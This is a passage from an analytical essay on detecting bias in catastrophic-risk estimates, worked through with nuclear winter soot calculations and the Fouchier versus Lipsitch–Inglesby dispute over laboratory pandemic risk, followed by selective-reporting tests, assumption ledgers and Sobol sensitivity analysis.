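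Ross makes the reverse accusation. He writes that scientists at the weapons laboratories do not collaborate with the university researchers who have worked on the subject for decades, and that the university researchers learn about the laboratories' work from talks and publications. He also objects that the laboratory scientists call their colleagues "the nuclear winter community", as if they stood outside the argument. If he is right, the lack of collaboration is a loss, because joint work could settle some of the disputed inputs. He accepts, though, that criticism of the university researchers is often fair. His article has a context too, since it appeared in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

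Results that go against an institution's interest deserve particular attention, and at least two appeared in the 1980s. In 1986, simulations by Robert Malone's team at Los Alamos, with Brian Toon as a co-author, showed that sunlight would lift much of the smoke above the rain, which strengthened the case for nuclear winter. That year Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the civilian National Center for Atmospheric Research, argued that the cooling would be much milder than the first studies had found. So an author's employer does not reliably predict what any one study will find, even if Ross is right about the general pattern.

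A motive is a reason to check a calculation closely, but not evidence that it is wrong. Nearly everyone who knows enough to estimate such a risk has some stake in it, so ignoring them all would leave almost nobody. For each estimate, the assessor can write down which way the authors' employer, funding and public positions would push it, then check whether the doubtful inputs lean the same way. If they do not, the assessor can set the motive aside.

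### One laboratory risk, two estimates

In late 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more contagious or more harmful. In the dispute that followed, each side published an estimate of the same kind of risk and the arithmetic behind it, and the two estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. They multiplied the yearly chance that someone in a laboratory catches the virus by the chance that this infection then spreads worldwide. They took the infection rate from US reports of incidents with dangerous pathogens from 2004 to 2010, which recorded four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.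 Published estimates of the chance of global spread ranged from 5% to 60%. The product is roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this kind of research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with a calculation for his own facility, where ten people worked. He concluded that an infection that spread to others would occur far less often than once in 33 billion years. He started with the same incident reports and the same 5% to 60%, so the whole gap comes from the reductions he applied.

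| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, of which the reports list none | 4 | Incident reports |
| Ten people with access, against an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | Number of staff |
| Safeguards beyond the usual ones for level 3 | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in the general population |
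| Antiviral drugs after a suspected exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness in earlier studies |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact, where an adult would normally have about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |
| All together | about 39 million | |

Dividing the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range by 39 million gives three chances in 100 billion per year, or once in 33 billion years. The 10 and the two 100s, all round numbers, account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, Fouchier's figure would be about once in 330,000 years. He was open about the 10, writing that nobody knew how much the extra safeguards reduced the risk and that he assumed a factor of at least that much.

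Lipsitch and Inglesby addressed each reduction in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, and four of their objections change the calculation.

Fouchier took zero observed infections to mean a rate below one in 70,000 person-years. But when no events occur in n years, the usual upper limit on the rate is 3/n, because a rate that high still has a 5% chance of producing none. Here the limit is 3 in 70,000, not much below the 4 in 70,000 he wanted to replace. The 70,000 person-years also include laboratories that worked with bacteria or at other safety levels, as Fouchier partly acknowledged.

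The objection about vaccines and drugs is that he counted their effect twice. Many of the laboratory workers in the incident reports already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% is largely the rate of infections that occurred despite these protections.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical data that drugs and vaccination together would reduce the amount of virus an infected worker gives off by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

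Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. In the one published simulation of such an accident, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby, the chance that the infection went undetected was around 5% to 15%. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and quarantine cuts the risk from the other nine a hundredfold. The overall risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11 of what it was, which is roughly a ninefold reduction. Even if quarantine eliminated the risk from those nine, the overall reduction would be only tenfold.

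In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations produced an outbreak of at least 50 people. Testing staff five times a week and isolating those who tested positive reduced this to 12% under favourable assumptions, a factor of 3.5. The virus is different, and it spreads before symptoms appear, so the figure does not transfer directly to influenza. Quarantine after a known accident should also work better than testing for an infection that nobody suspects, but a factor of 3.5 is still far below 100.

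With these four corrections, using a factor of 8 for infectiousness and 9 for quarantine, Fouchier's estimate rises from once in 33 billion years to about once in six million years. The gap between the two sides shrinks from a factor of 39 million to about 7,000. Most of the remaining gap comes from the two corrected factors and the tenfold allowance for extra safeguards, which Lipsitch and Inglesby called arbitrary, though they agreed that some allowance was justified.

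Even the corrected figure covers only accidents inside the laboratory. In each of three widely reported incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, dangerous material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. Vaccination and quarantine in Rotterdam would not protect someone who received such a sample elsewhere. If the chance of an infection by that route were one in a million per year, and 60% of such infections spread, that route alone would contribute more risk than everything in the corrected calculation. When an estimate is this small, the assessor should look for routes that bypass the safeguards before debating how well each safeguard works.

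Lipsitch and Inglesby also had a position to defend, as the title of their article shows, and some of their choices push the estimate up. They applied the record of ordinary level 3 laboratories to work that mostly takes place in better-protected ones. Their range for global spread goes up to 60%, but the simulation they cite gives 10% to 20%, and using that range would put the yearly risk at 0.02% to 0.04%. Other factors push the estimate down. They divided infections at level 3 by the years of operation of laboratories at all levels, which makes the rate too low, and many infections go unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figure might be too high as well as too low, whereas Fouchier called his adjustments conservative. His figure therefore needs the larger correction, but theirs is also rough, as they said.

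Fouchier declared at the end of his letter that he worked in the field with European and American public funding and was an inventor on a related patent. Readers could not have learned from this which of his factors was doubtful. It is more revealing to check whether an author keeps an assumption when it becomes inconvenient. In 2011 Fouchier had described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2015 he argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably not spread efficiently between people. But part of the case for the research was that results in ferrets help to predict which viruses threaten people, so an argument that lowers the estimated risk also lowers the estimated benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied this reasoning to their own estimate. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, they wrote, their risk estimate should fall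 to a quarter of its value, and most of the warnings that health authorities drew from the research would be false alarms.

Later estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) multiplied a 0.03% chance of an infection in the community by a 10% chance that it would cause a pandemic, which gives 3 in 100,000. A later estimate by Klotz, cited by Cohen and colleagues, used reported releases from 2003 to 2017 and put the risk of a pandemic from 14 laboratories over five years at about 2.5%, or about 0.04% per laboratory-year. These estimates are not fully independent, since Klotz took the 5% to 60% range into account when he chose his 10%, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had cited his earlier work.

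The assessment that the US government commissioned from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific comes closer to an outside view. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, it put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range covers the whole United States, so the risk per laboratory would be lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but still far above Fouchier's.

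### Do prior views change the analysis?

In the pathogen dispute, people with a stake in the answer chose numbers that helped their case, but one dispute cannot show how common this is. Testing that requires many researchers who answer the same question with the same data and whose views are recorded before they begin. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, a 2024 working paper by George Borjas and Nate Breznau, analyses an experiment of this kind. After stating their views on immigration policy, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes.

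The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Participants also graded one another's methods, and gave lower grades to teams with strong views in either direction. Those teams' weaker methods helped produce the difference in results.

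In an earlier paper on the same experiment, Breznau and a large group of co-authors reported in 2022 that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the wide variation in results. The two findings are compatible, because teams at opposite ends of the political range can differ on average while most of the variation comes from other choices, many of them unrelated to politics. Nobody could assign the researchers' views at random, so some other difference between the teams may explain part of the pattern.

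The experiment makes it plausible that prior views affect estimates of catastrophic risk without any fraud, through many small decisions that each look reasonable. Modellers of a nuclear war or a laboratory accident make at least as many such decisions, with less data to constrain them, so the effect could well be larger there, though nobody has measured it. The experiment's grading is worth copying, because an assessor can remove the results and authors' names from a set of studies, ask outsiders to grade the methods, and see whether the highest and lowest estimates come from the weakest designs.

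### Testing for selective reporting

Prior views and interests can also affect which results researchers publish. If teams tend to leave out results that are weak or unwelcome, the published estimates will be biased even when every one of them is an honest calculation. A regression can sometimes detect this. For each published estimate i, the assessor needs the estimate itself and its standard error, and fits the line

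estimateᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × standard errorᵢ + remaining errorᵢ

Without selective reporting, estimates from imprecise studies should scatter more widely than those from precise ones, but around the same value, so β₁ should be near zero. If researchers publish only results that differ clearly from zero, an imprecise study needs a large estimate to be published. Estimates then rise with their standard errors, and β₁ is positive. The intercept β₀ is the estimate the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, and serves as a rough correction for selective reporting.

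Suppose the true effect is 1, and researchers publish a result only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The published studies will then have these averages.

| Standard error | Average published estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 |

The plain average of the four rows is 2.4, more than twice the true value of 1. A straight line fitted with more weight on the precise studies (each weighted by one over its squared standard error) has an intercept of about 0.6. That is closer to the true value but too low, because the true relation is curved. The test detects selective reporting better than it corrects for it.

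In *Selective reporting and the social cost of carbon* (2015), Tomas Havranek and colleagues applied this approach to 809 estimates from 101 studies of the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars that one more tonne of emissions would cause. Estimates whose 95% confidence interval included zero were less likely to appear in the literature, which would bias the published figures upwards. The evidence for this selective reporting was stronger in peer-reviewed journals than in unpublished papers. Even with hundreds of estimates, the correction was very imprecise, with a corrected mean anywhere between 0 and 130 dollars per tonne of carbon.

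A positive slope can also appear without bias. Many quantities in risk assessment are products of uncertain factors, so larger estimates naturally have larger standard errors. A study that estimates a risk at 10%, give or take a factor of two, has ten times the standard error of one that estimates it at 1% with the same relative uncertainty. Havranek's team checked that lopsided confidence intervals did not explain its result. When the estimates are all positive, taking their logarithms before fitting the slope removes much of the problem.

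Most catastrophic risks do not have enough estimates for the test. The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, advises against tests of this kind with fewer than ten studies, and even with ten, they can detect only strong selection. The nine recent nuclear winter studies in the Johns Hopkins appendix are too few, even before allowing for their shared inputs. Simulations that start with a fixed 5 Tg of soot also have no standard error that includes the uncertainty about the amount of soot. Fouchier gave no range that reflected his doubts about his own factors, and respondents to surveys of AI risk usually state a probability without any margin. In such fields the assessor has to ask the teams directly which scenarios they ran, how many they left out of the paper, and why.

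## Checking which way each assumption leans

Tests for selective reporting need many estimates, but an assessor can look for bias in a single estimate by recording whether each assumption raises or lowers it.

### Building the ledger

The assessor first writes the result as a product or, if multiplication doesn't fit, as a chain of steps. The assessor then gives each assumption its own row in a ledger. Assumptions with no number attached are the easiest to miss. Leaving a process out of a model sets its effect to zero, and a formula with no term for the share of fuel that burns sets that share at 100%.

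Each row records the value, its source, the quality of the evidence, and whether a neutral analyst would set it higher or lower. A neutral analyst has nothing to gain from either answer and considers an overestimate as bad as an equally large underestimate. Assessors have their own leanings, so it is better to ask several outsiders and to get their values before showing them the published one. People who know that a study used 80% tend to give an answer near 80%.

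The assessor can use NUSAP, a scheme that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out in 1990, to judge the quality of the evidence. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, where pedigree means how the number was produced. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes how experts score each aspect of pedigree from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong), using a written description of each level to make the scores less arbitrary. Different kinds of information need different criteria, and four are common for emission data.

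| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | No clear relation to the quantity the model needs | Exact measure of that quantity |
| Evidence | Speculation | Many direct measurements |
| Method | No visible rigour | Best available practice |
| Validation | None | Agreement with independent measurements |

*Towards a Synthesis* applied such a scheme to Dutch estimates of the solvents that evaporate from paint. It lists the assumptions behind the figures for imported paint: one lump sum for all types, an average solvent content, and a rule for dividing the paint among five sectors of the economy. The amount of thinner that painters added was an expert guess. A reader who saw only the national total would not know about these assumptions.

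The analyst had the most freedom in choosing the numbers with low pedigree scores, so a preference could most easily have affected those choices. The score does not show whether a number is too high or too low.

### What a one-sided ledger means

If analysts' errors were random, each doubtful assumption would be as likely to push the result up as down. With n such assumptions, the probability that all of them lean the same way is

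2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If each assumption is independent and equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, the chance that all of them lean the same way is 1 in 16 for five assumptions and 1 in 128 for eight. All eight of Fouchier's changes to the estimate for his influenza laboratory lowered the risk. One would expect most of them to do so, because he was adjusting for a laboratory with better safeguards than most, but the fact that none raised it is still a reason to look for omissions.

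The count of assumptions that lean each way is easy to distort. Splitting one assumption into three rows triples its weight. The count also ignores size, and a single error of a factor of ten outweighs five errors of 20%, so it helps to write a rough size beside each lean. The search for doubtful assumptions can also be one-sided, because a critic who believes an estimate is too high will mostly find reasons to support that belief.

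### How cautious choices compound

Small leans matter because they multiply. Suppose a result is the product of five independent lognormal factors, meaning that the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed. If each natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7, each factor has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice its median.

An analyst who wants to be safe sets every factor at its 95th percentile. That percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so each value is e^(1.645 × 0.7), or 3.16, times its median. The product of the five factors is then 3.16⁵, or about 316, times the median result.

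The true 95th percentile of the product is far lower, because five independent factors rarely all come out high together. The variances of the logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √5, or 1.57. The product's 95th percentile is therefore e^(1.645 × 1.57), about 13 times its median. The true value would exceed the analyst's figure about one time in 8,500, instead of the intended one time in 20.

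| Percentile chosen for every factor | Product (median result = 1) | True value at that percentile | Percentile where the product really lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60th | 2.4 | 1.5 | 71st |
| 70th | 6.3 | 2.3 | 88th |
| 80th | 19 | 3.7 | 97th |
| 95th | 316 | 13 | 99.99th |

In practice, analysts probably pick values closer to the 70th percentile. Each value is then only 1.44 times its median, which few referees would query, but multiplying five of them makes the result six times too high. An analyst who picks the 30th percentile each time to avoid sounding alarmist gets a result six times too low.

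The calculation assumes that the five factors are independent. If they all rose and fell together perfectly, the true 95th percentile would also be 316 times the median, and the cautious analyst would be right.

Whether an assumption appears to lean also depends on whether the neutral value is a median or a mean. The mean of a lognormal factor is higher than its median, here 1.28 times as high. If the factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the result, which is 3.4 times the median. An estimate of expected deaths should therefore use means, and an assessor who compared those means with medians would wrongly find an upward lean in every row.

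### When caution belongs in an estimate

Deliberate caution is legitimate when one kind of error does much more harm than the other and the analyst states how much safety margin was added. An engineer designs a bridge for more than the expected load because a collapse is far worse than some wasted steel. The analyst should add the margin once, at the end, where a reader can see it and remove it.

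Cautious assumptions make a best estimate misleading, because readers take the figure as the most likely one and may add their own safety margin. They also distort comparisons between risks. Suppose two dangers have the same median, but one team sets its five factors at their medians and the other sets its five at their 70th percentiles. The second danger will look six times as large, and a funder who divides money in proportion to risk will give it six sevenths of the budget. Errors in either direction can often do harm. Overestimating the danger of a virus experiment could stop research that would have helped to prevent a pandemic, and underestimating it could let an experiment go ahead that starts one.

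### The inputs to nuclear winter

The soot estimates in nuclear winter research suit a ledger well because they are products. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, calculated the soot from each bomb with a formula that simplifies to

soot = people per km² × area burned × fuel per person × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that escapes rain

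Suppose a bomb hits a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre and the fire burns 13 square kilometres, where 260,000 people live. At 11 tonnes of fuel per person, the area contains 2.86 million tonnes. All of it burns, about 2% of the mass becomes soot, and 80% of the soot escapes the rain that the fire produces. That leaves 47,000 tonnes of soot. A hundred such bombs would produce 4.7 million tonnes (4.7 Tg), close to the usual figure for a war between India and Pakistan.

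The number of warheads and their targets then set the scale of the war. For a war between the United States and Russia, the ledger below uses *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, a 2008 Physics Today article by Toon, Robock and Turco. The pedigree scores are rough averages over the four criteria, and another assessor's could easily differ by a point.

| Assumption | Value | Source | Pedigree | Lean |
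|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads used | 4,400 | Scenario | 1 | Up |
| Targets | Places with the most to burn | Scenario | 1 | Up |
| Area burned | 13 km² for 15 kilotons, rising in proportion to yield | Hiroshima | 2 | Up |
| Share of fuel that burns | 100% | Assumption | 0 | Up |
| Fuel per person | 11 tonnes | Production statistics from about 1980 | 2 | Down for the United States, unknown elsewhere |
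| Soot per tonne burned | About 20 kg | Much smaller fires | 1 | Unknown |
| Share that escapes rain | 80% | 1990 paper, forest fires | 1 | Disputed |
| Smoke other than soot | Left out in 2007 | Omission | 0 | Down |

### Warheads and targets

The National Academies committee expects a country to fire about half its arsenal, because several things would probably keep it from firing everything. Some warheads would be in reserve or under maintenance, and an enemy would destroy others before launch. Countries might also escalate in steps and stop before using all their weapons. The committee does not name any of the studies that assumed full use, and it notes that major studies from 1975, 1985 and 2019 all assumed half.

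The 2008 article appears to assume that the United States and Russia would use every warhead they were allowed to deploy. According to Naval Gazing, it assumed 4,400 warheads, the combined limit under a 2002 treaty. The committee's large-war scenario uses 2,000, though the committee cautions that the real number could be less than half or more than double that. The difference in soot would be smaller than the difference in warheads if the attackers hit the densest cities first, because later warheads would hit places with less to burn.

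The choice of targets probably matters more. In the committee's large war, only 400 of the 2,000 warheads explode in or next to urban areas, and in its regional war only 20 of 150 do. Toon and colleagues aimed all 100 of theirs at cities. Naval Gazing objects that no military planner would choose targets as the 2008 article did, by placing warheads wherever there was most to burn and spacing them so that the fires would not overlap. Earlier studies were closer to the committee's assumptions. The first major nuclear winter paper, in 1983, put 20% of its targets in urban or industrial areas, and a 1985 National Research Council study aimed 28% of its weapons at urban sites.

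The world's nuclear arsenals shrank by about four fifths between 1985 and 2023, but 150 Tg remained a standard estimate of the smoke from a large war. Naval Gazing finds this suspicious, and it is a fair reason to look closely, because if one input falls and the result stays the same, some other input must have risen. But there is also a physical explanation. Toon and colleagues calculated that small weapons aimed at city centres can produce a hundred times as much smoke per kiloton as earlier studies had estimated for large weapons in a full-scale war.

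Toon's group has also argued that a small country would probably aim at population centres, where a few weapons do the most damage. Researchers outside government cannot check this against real war plans. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US arsenal, funded the National Academies study, and this is relevant context for the committee's view of targeting.

A scenario is a premise, so it can be extreme without making the calculation wrong. If a hundred bombs did hit city centres, 5 Tg of soot might be the right estimate. The bias comes from quoting that estimate as the effect of a likely war.

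### Fire and soot

Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons. The National Academies committee puts the area burned at 11.4 square kilometres in Hiroshima and a quarter of that in Nagasaki. The average is about 7, so an assumed 13 square kilometres is nearly twice as large. The usual reply is that hills sheltered much of Nagasaki, which makes it a poor model for a flat city.

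The area a weapon burns grows more slowly than its yield. Scaling up from 13 square kilometres at 15 kilotons in proportion to yield gives 87 at 100 kilotons. The committee calculates that a 100-kiloton airburst would expose about 53 square kilometres to enough heat to ignite materials in a modern city, so proportional scaling overstates the area by a factor of about 1.6. The committee adds that such calculations probably still exaggerate a weapon's range in a real city, because they ignore shade from buildings. In a three-dimensional simulation of a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco, including the buildings made the exposed area much smaller. However, the calculations also leave out fires that spread and fires started by broken gas lines and damaged wiring. Such indirect causes started more than half of the fires at Hiroshima.

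Assuming that all the fuel in the burned area burns can only overestimate how much burns. Naval Gazing points out that collapsed buildings tend to shield the materials inside them. According to the National Academies, researchers do not understand rubble fires well. In past attacks, some rubble burned more slowly than expected, while blast damage made other buildings catch fire more easily.

Toon and colleagues gave a range for how much soot each material produces per tonne burned. Wood, which makes up 83% of the fuel, turns between 0.2% and 2% of its mass into soot, and they used 1%. Using the low end for every material would lower the overall figure from 2% to about 0.8%, and using the high end would raise it to about 3.5%. Their 2% is well inside that range and shows no obvious lean, but the range itself has weak support. SCOPE, an international scientific committee that reviewed the subject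 in the 1980s, warned that such estimates extrapolate from much smaller fires and could be considerably wrong.

Some choices in the 2007 paper lower the estimate. Toon and colleagues left out smoke other than soot, although they expected it to add to the climate effect. They also ignored urban vegetation. The formula in Physics Today later added a fixed 8,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, about what the 2007 paper had attributed to vegetation. This raises the fuel estimate by 4% in a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre and by 73% in one with 1,000.

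Of the six rows with a clear direction, four lean up and two lean down. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than two thirds of the time, so the count is not evidence of bias. The sizes of the leans are more informative, because several of the upward ones are close to a factor of two or larger. Two of the four upward leans, warheads and targets, concern what kind of war is fought. For someone who asks only how much soot would come from cities already on fire, the main remaining upward leans are the area burned and the share of fuel that burns.

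### The critics' ledger

The same check applies to the critics. Naval Gazing lists six errors in the 2008 article and multiplies their effects to conclude that the article overestimates by a factor of 48 to 468.

| Claimed error | Factor | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too many warheads | 1.5 | 2.2, from the National Academies scenario |
| Targets chosen for what would burn | 2 | Up to 5, if only a fifth of warheads hit urban areas |
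| Hiroshima burned more than a normal city would | 2 | 1.8, from the average of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Modern cities burn less than those of the 1940s | 1–2 | Unknown |
| Burned area in proportion to yield | 2–3 | About 1.6 for a 100-kiloton warhead |
| Too much soot reaches the stratosphere | 4–13 | Disputed, and dependent on simulations of fires and rising smoke |

Individually, the factors on the list are more reasonable than their total suggests. The National Academies scenario would support larger values for the first two. The yield factor is too large because Naval Gazing calculated it for a 400-kiloton warhead, while the article used 100-kiloton ones. The evidence on modern cities is that fire deaths per person have halved since the 1940s, but smoke alarms and better medical care would reduce deaths even if buildings burned just as easily.

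The way the factors combine is a bigger problem. All six lower the estimate, and the list has no row for anything that might raise it, such as fuel per person or smoke other than soot. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends also repeats the compounding error. If the three ranges are independent, a combined range with the same chance of containing the truth as each of them would run from about 73 to 306. That is still a very large correction, and the disputed last row contributes more to it than any other.

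Naval Gazing also compares the article with an older study and takes the difference as a sign that the article's soot figures are inflated. The older study estimated about 21 Tg from 3,030 warheads of 500 kilotons, and the article 28 Tg from 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons. But the two attacks burned similar areas, so if both studies count the same kind of smoke, their estimates of soot per square kilometre differ by only about a third. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many warheads it takes to burn that much urban area.

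Naval Gazing concludes that an anti-nuclear agenda drives the research more than scientific standards do. A ledger of which way each assumption leans cannot show that, because researchers who reuse the inputs of earlier papers would produce the same pattern as researchers who choose inputs to get a high estimate.

### Testing the fuel figure

In 1986, Kerry Emanuel called the amounts of fuel unrealistic. Fuel per person is the only disputed input that researchers have since re-estimated in detail. The figure of 11 tonnes per person, give or take 4, came from a top-down calculation in 1990. Turco, Toon and others took the quantities of wood, petroleum products, plastics and asphalt that developed countries produced each year, estimated how long each material stayed in use, and divided the total by the population. Toon and colleagues compared the result with a 1989 survey of American cities,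 which implied 8.7 to 17 tonnes per person.

Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *COMBUST*, estimated the mass of burnable material in American buildings from the bottom up. They started with another team's map of building mass, which combined building outlines with satellite-based estimates of height and type, and kept only the materials that burn, such as timber and bitumen. They then added furniture and other contents, estimated from each building's floor area and use in property records. For the United States without Alaska and Hawaii, the total was 6.9 billion tonnes, or 20.8 tonnes per person, of which 18.2 were building materials and 2.6 were contents. The low and high versions of the building map gave 16.0 and 23.7 tonnes per person.

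Even the low version is almost 50% higher than the old figure. Part of the gap may reflect the choice of country, since the 11 tonnes was an average for the whole developed world around 1980, and Americans live in large houses that often have timber frames. But the dataset's estimate for 1975 is 18.7 tonnes per person in metropolitan counties, so the old figure was not too high for the United States.

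Toon and Robock co-authored the new estimate, and Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, paid for it. Someone who looked only at their interests would have predicted a high number. But nearly nine tenths of the figure depends on a building map from a separate team, and that map's total for all American structures agrees with other studies. Uhl and colleagues have also published their data, so a critic can repeat the calculation.

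The numbers need checking. The totals for metropolitan and other counties add up to 7.7 billion tonnes, not 6.9 billion, which would raise the average to about 23.5 tonnes per person. The building map's heights are typically off by about three metres, roughly one storey. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over millions of buildings, but a tendency to overestimate the height of low houses would not.

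Such an error would matter because most of the fuel is in single-family homes, which account for 16 of the 20.8 tonnes. High-rises and skyscrapers together account for about 0.1. Average fuel is 34.5 tonnes per person outside metropolitan areas and 21.7 within them, and it may well be lower in dense city centres. The soot formula multiplies fuel per person by population density, so the fuel figure should come from the places where the bombs fall. Combining a city centre's population density with a suburb's fuel per person would overestimate the soot.

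The American figure is also weak evidence for how much fuel there is in Russia, India or Pakistan. Toon and colleagues had no direct survey of cities in developing countries, so they compared vehicles, waste, carbon emissions and the use of plant products. These comparisons suggested between 0.33 and 0.56 times as much fuel per person as in the developed world. They chose about 0.5, towards the top of that range, because city dwellers usually own more than the national average. They also noted that two thirds of the buildings in Tehran are unreinforced masonry, which contains little wood.

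Finally, fuel that is present does not always burn. The standard American handbook on nuclear weapons, which the National Academies committee cites, gives the minimum for a firestorm as about 39,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. At 11 tonnes per person, a district needs about 3,500 people per square kilometre to reach that level, but at 20.8 tonnes it needs only about 1,900. The new figure therefore means that many more suburbs have enough fuel for a firestorm, but a firestorm also requires light wind and more than half of the buildings to be on fire.

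The dataset allows a better test than any national average because it divides the country into squares 250 metres wide. A team could choose plausible targets, draw the burned area around each one and add up the fuel inside. The result would be more convincing if people outside both camps chose the targets before anyone saw the totals.

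## Using sensitivity analysis to find what drives the result

In a sensitivity analysis, the assessor varies a model's inputs and structure to see how much each changes the result. Researchers have studied fuel per person more closely than any other input to the soot formula, but it may not matter most. Toon's group put it at 11 tonnes, give or take 4, and the group's soot yields ranged from 0.8% to 3.5% of the burned mass. If both ranges are equally likely to contain the true values, soot yield contributes nearly four times as much as fuel to the variance of their product on a logarithmic scale.

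### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest version, the analyst sets every input to its best estimate, then changes one input at a time to a low and a high value, keeping the others fixed, and records the results. With k inputs, this takes only 2k + 1 runs of the model, and the output is easy to read. But this method misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

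Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, and a virus escapes only if both fail. An analyst who starts with both working and switches off only one at a time will find that nothing escapes in either case. The analyst would therefore assign each safeguard an effect of zero, although the two together are all that prevents an escape.

Changing one input at a time leaves more combinations untested as the number of inputs grows. If each input runs from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. Changing one input at a time from the center tests only points inside the largest ball that fits in that cube. The ball takes up 52% of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten.

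### Varying everything together

A global sensitivity analysis gives every input a probability distribution, draws values for all of them at once and runs the model many times. It then divides the variance of the result among the inputs. The standard measures are Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced. For a result Y and independent inputs X₁ to Xₖ, the first-order index of input i is

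Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ has a particular value and everything else varies. The index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone discovered the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the true value of every input except Xᵢ. It includes Xᵢ's interactions with other inputs, so the gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ measures how much Xᵢ matters through those interactions. If there are no interactions, Tᵢ equals Sᵢ and the first-order indices add up to 1.

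If the laboratory's two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, each has a first-order index of 9% and a total index of 91%. Both safeguards looked irrelevant when changed one at a time, but their total indices show that both are crucial.

To estimate the indices, the analyst draws two tables of N random sets of inputs, A and B, and runs the model on both. For each input, the analyst then copies table A, replaces that input's column with the one from B, and runs the model again. Any difference between the results for a row of A and the same row of the copy comes from that input. Half the average squared difference, divided by the variance of the results, estimates Tᵢ, and a similar comparison with B estimates Sᵢ. The procedure takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, or 12,000 for ten inputs and N = 1,000. A spreadsheet model can finish these runs in seconds. For a climate model that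 takes days per run, the analyst has to screen out unimportant inputs first or fit a fast statistical approximation to the model.

### Where a small lean does most damage

Suppose a risk estimate is the product of three independent lognormal factors whose logarithms have standard deviations of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The variance of the result's logarithm is 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.04, or 1.29, and the factors account for 78%, 19% and 3% of it.

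| Standard deviation of the factor's logarithm | Share of the variance of the log result | First-order index for the result itself | Total index for the result itself | Effect on the result of leaning half a standard deviation upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78% | 65% | 87% | × 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 11% | 31% | × 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 2% | 5% | × 1.11 |

The factors add on the logarithmic scale, so they don't interact. They multiply on the ordinary scale, where interactions account for 22% of the variance. The logarithmic scale is usually more useful for risks that could differ by factors of ten.

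The last column is the most useful for a reviewer looking for bias. Leaning by half a standard deviation means picking about the 69th percentile, which raises the result by 65% for the most uncertain factor but only 11% for the least uncertain. A reviewer is therefore likely to find more bias by spending an hour on the first factor than on the third.

Variance shares exaggerate the differences between the factors, however, because they square the standard deviations. If the analyst's estimates of all three factors are biased in the same direction by half a standard deviation, the factors contribute 59%, 29% and 12% of the shift in the result's logarithm. The second factor therefore deserves more attention than its 19% share of the variance suggests.

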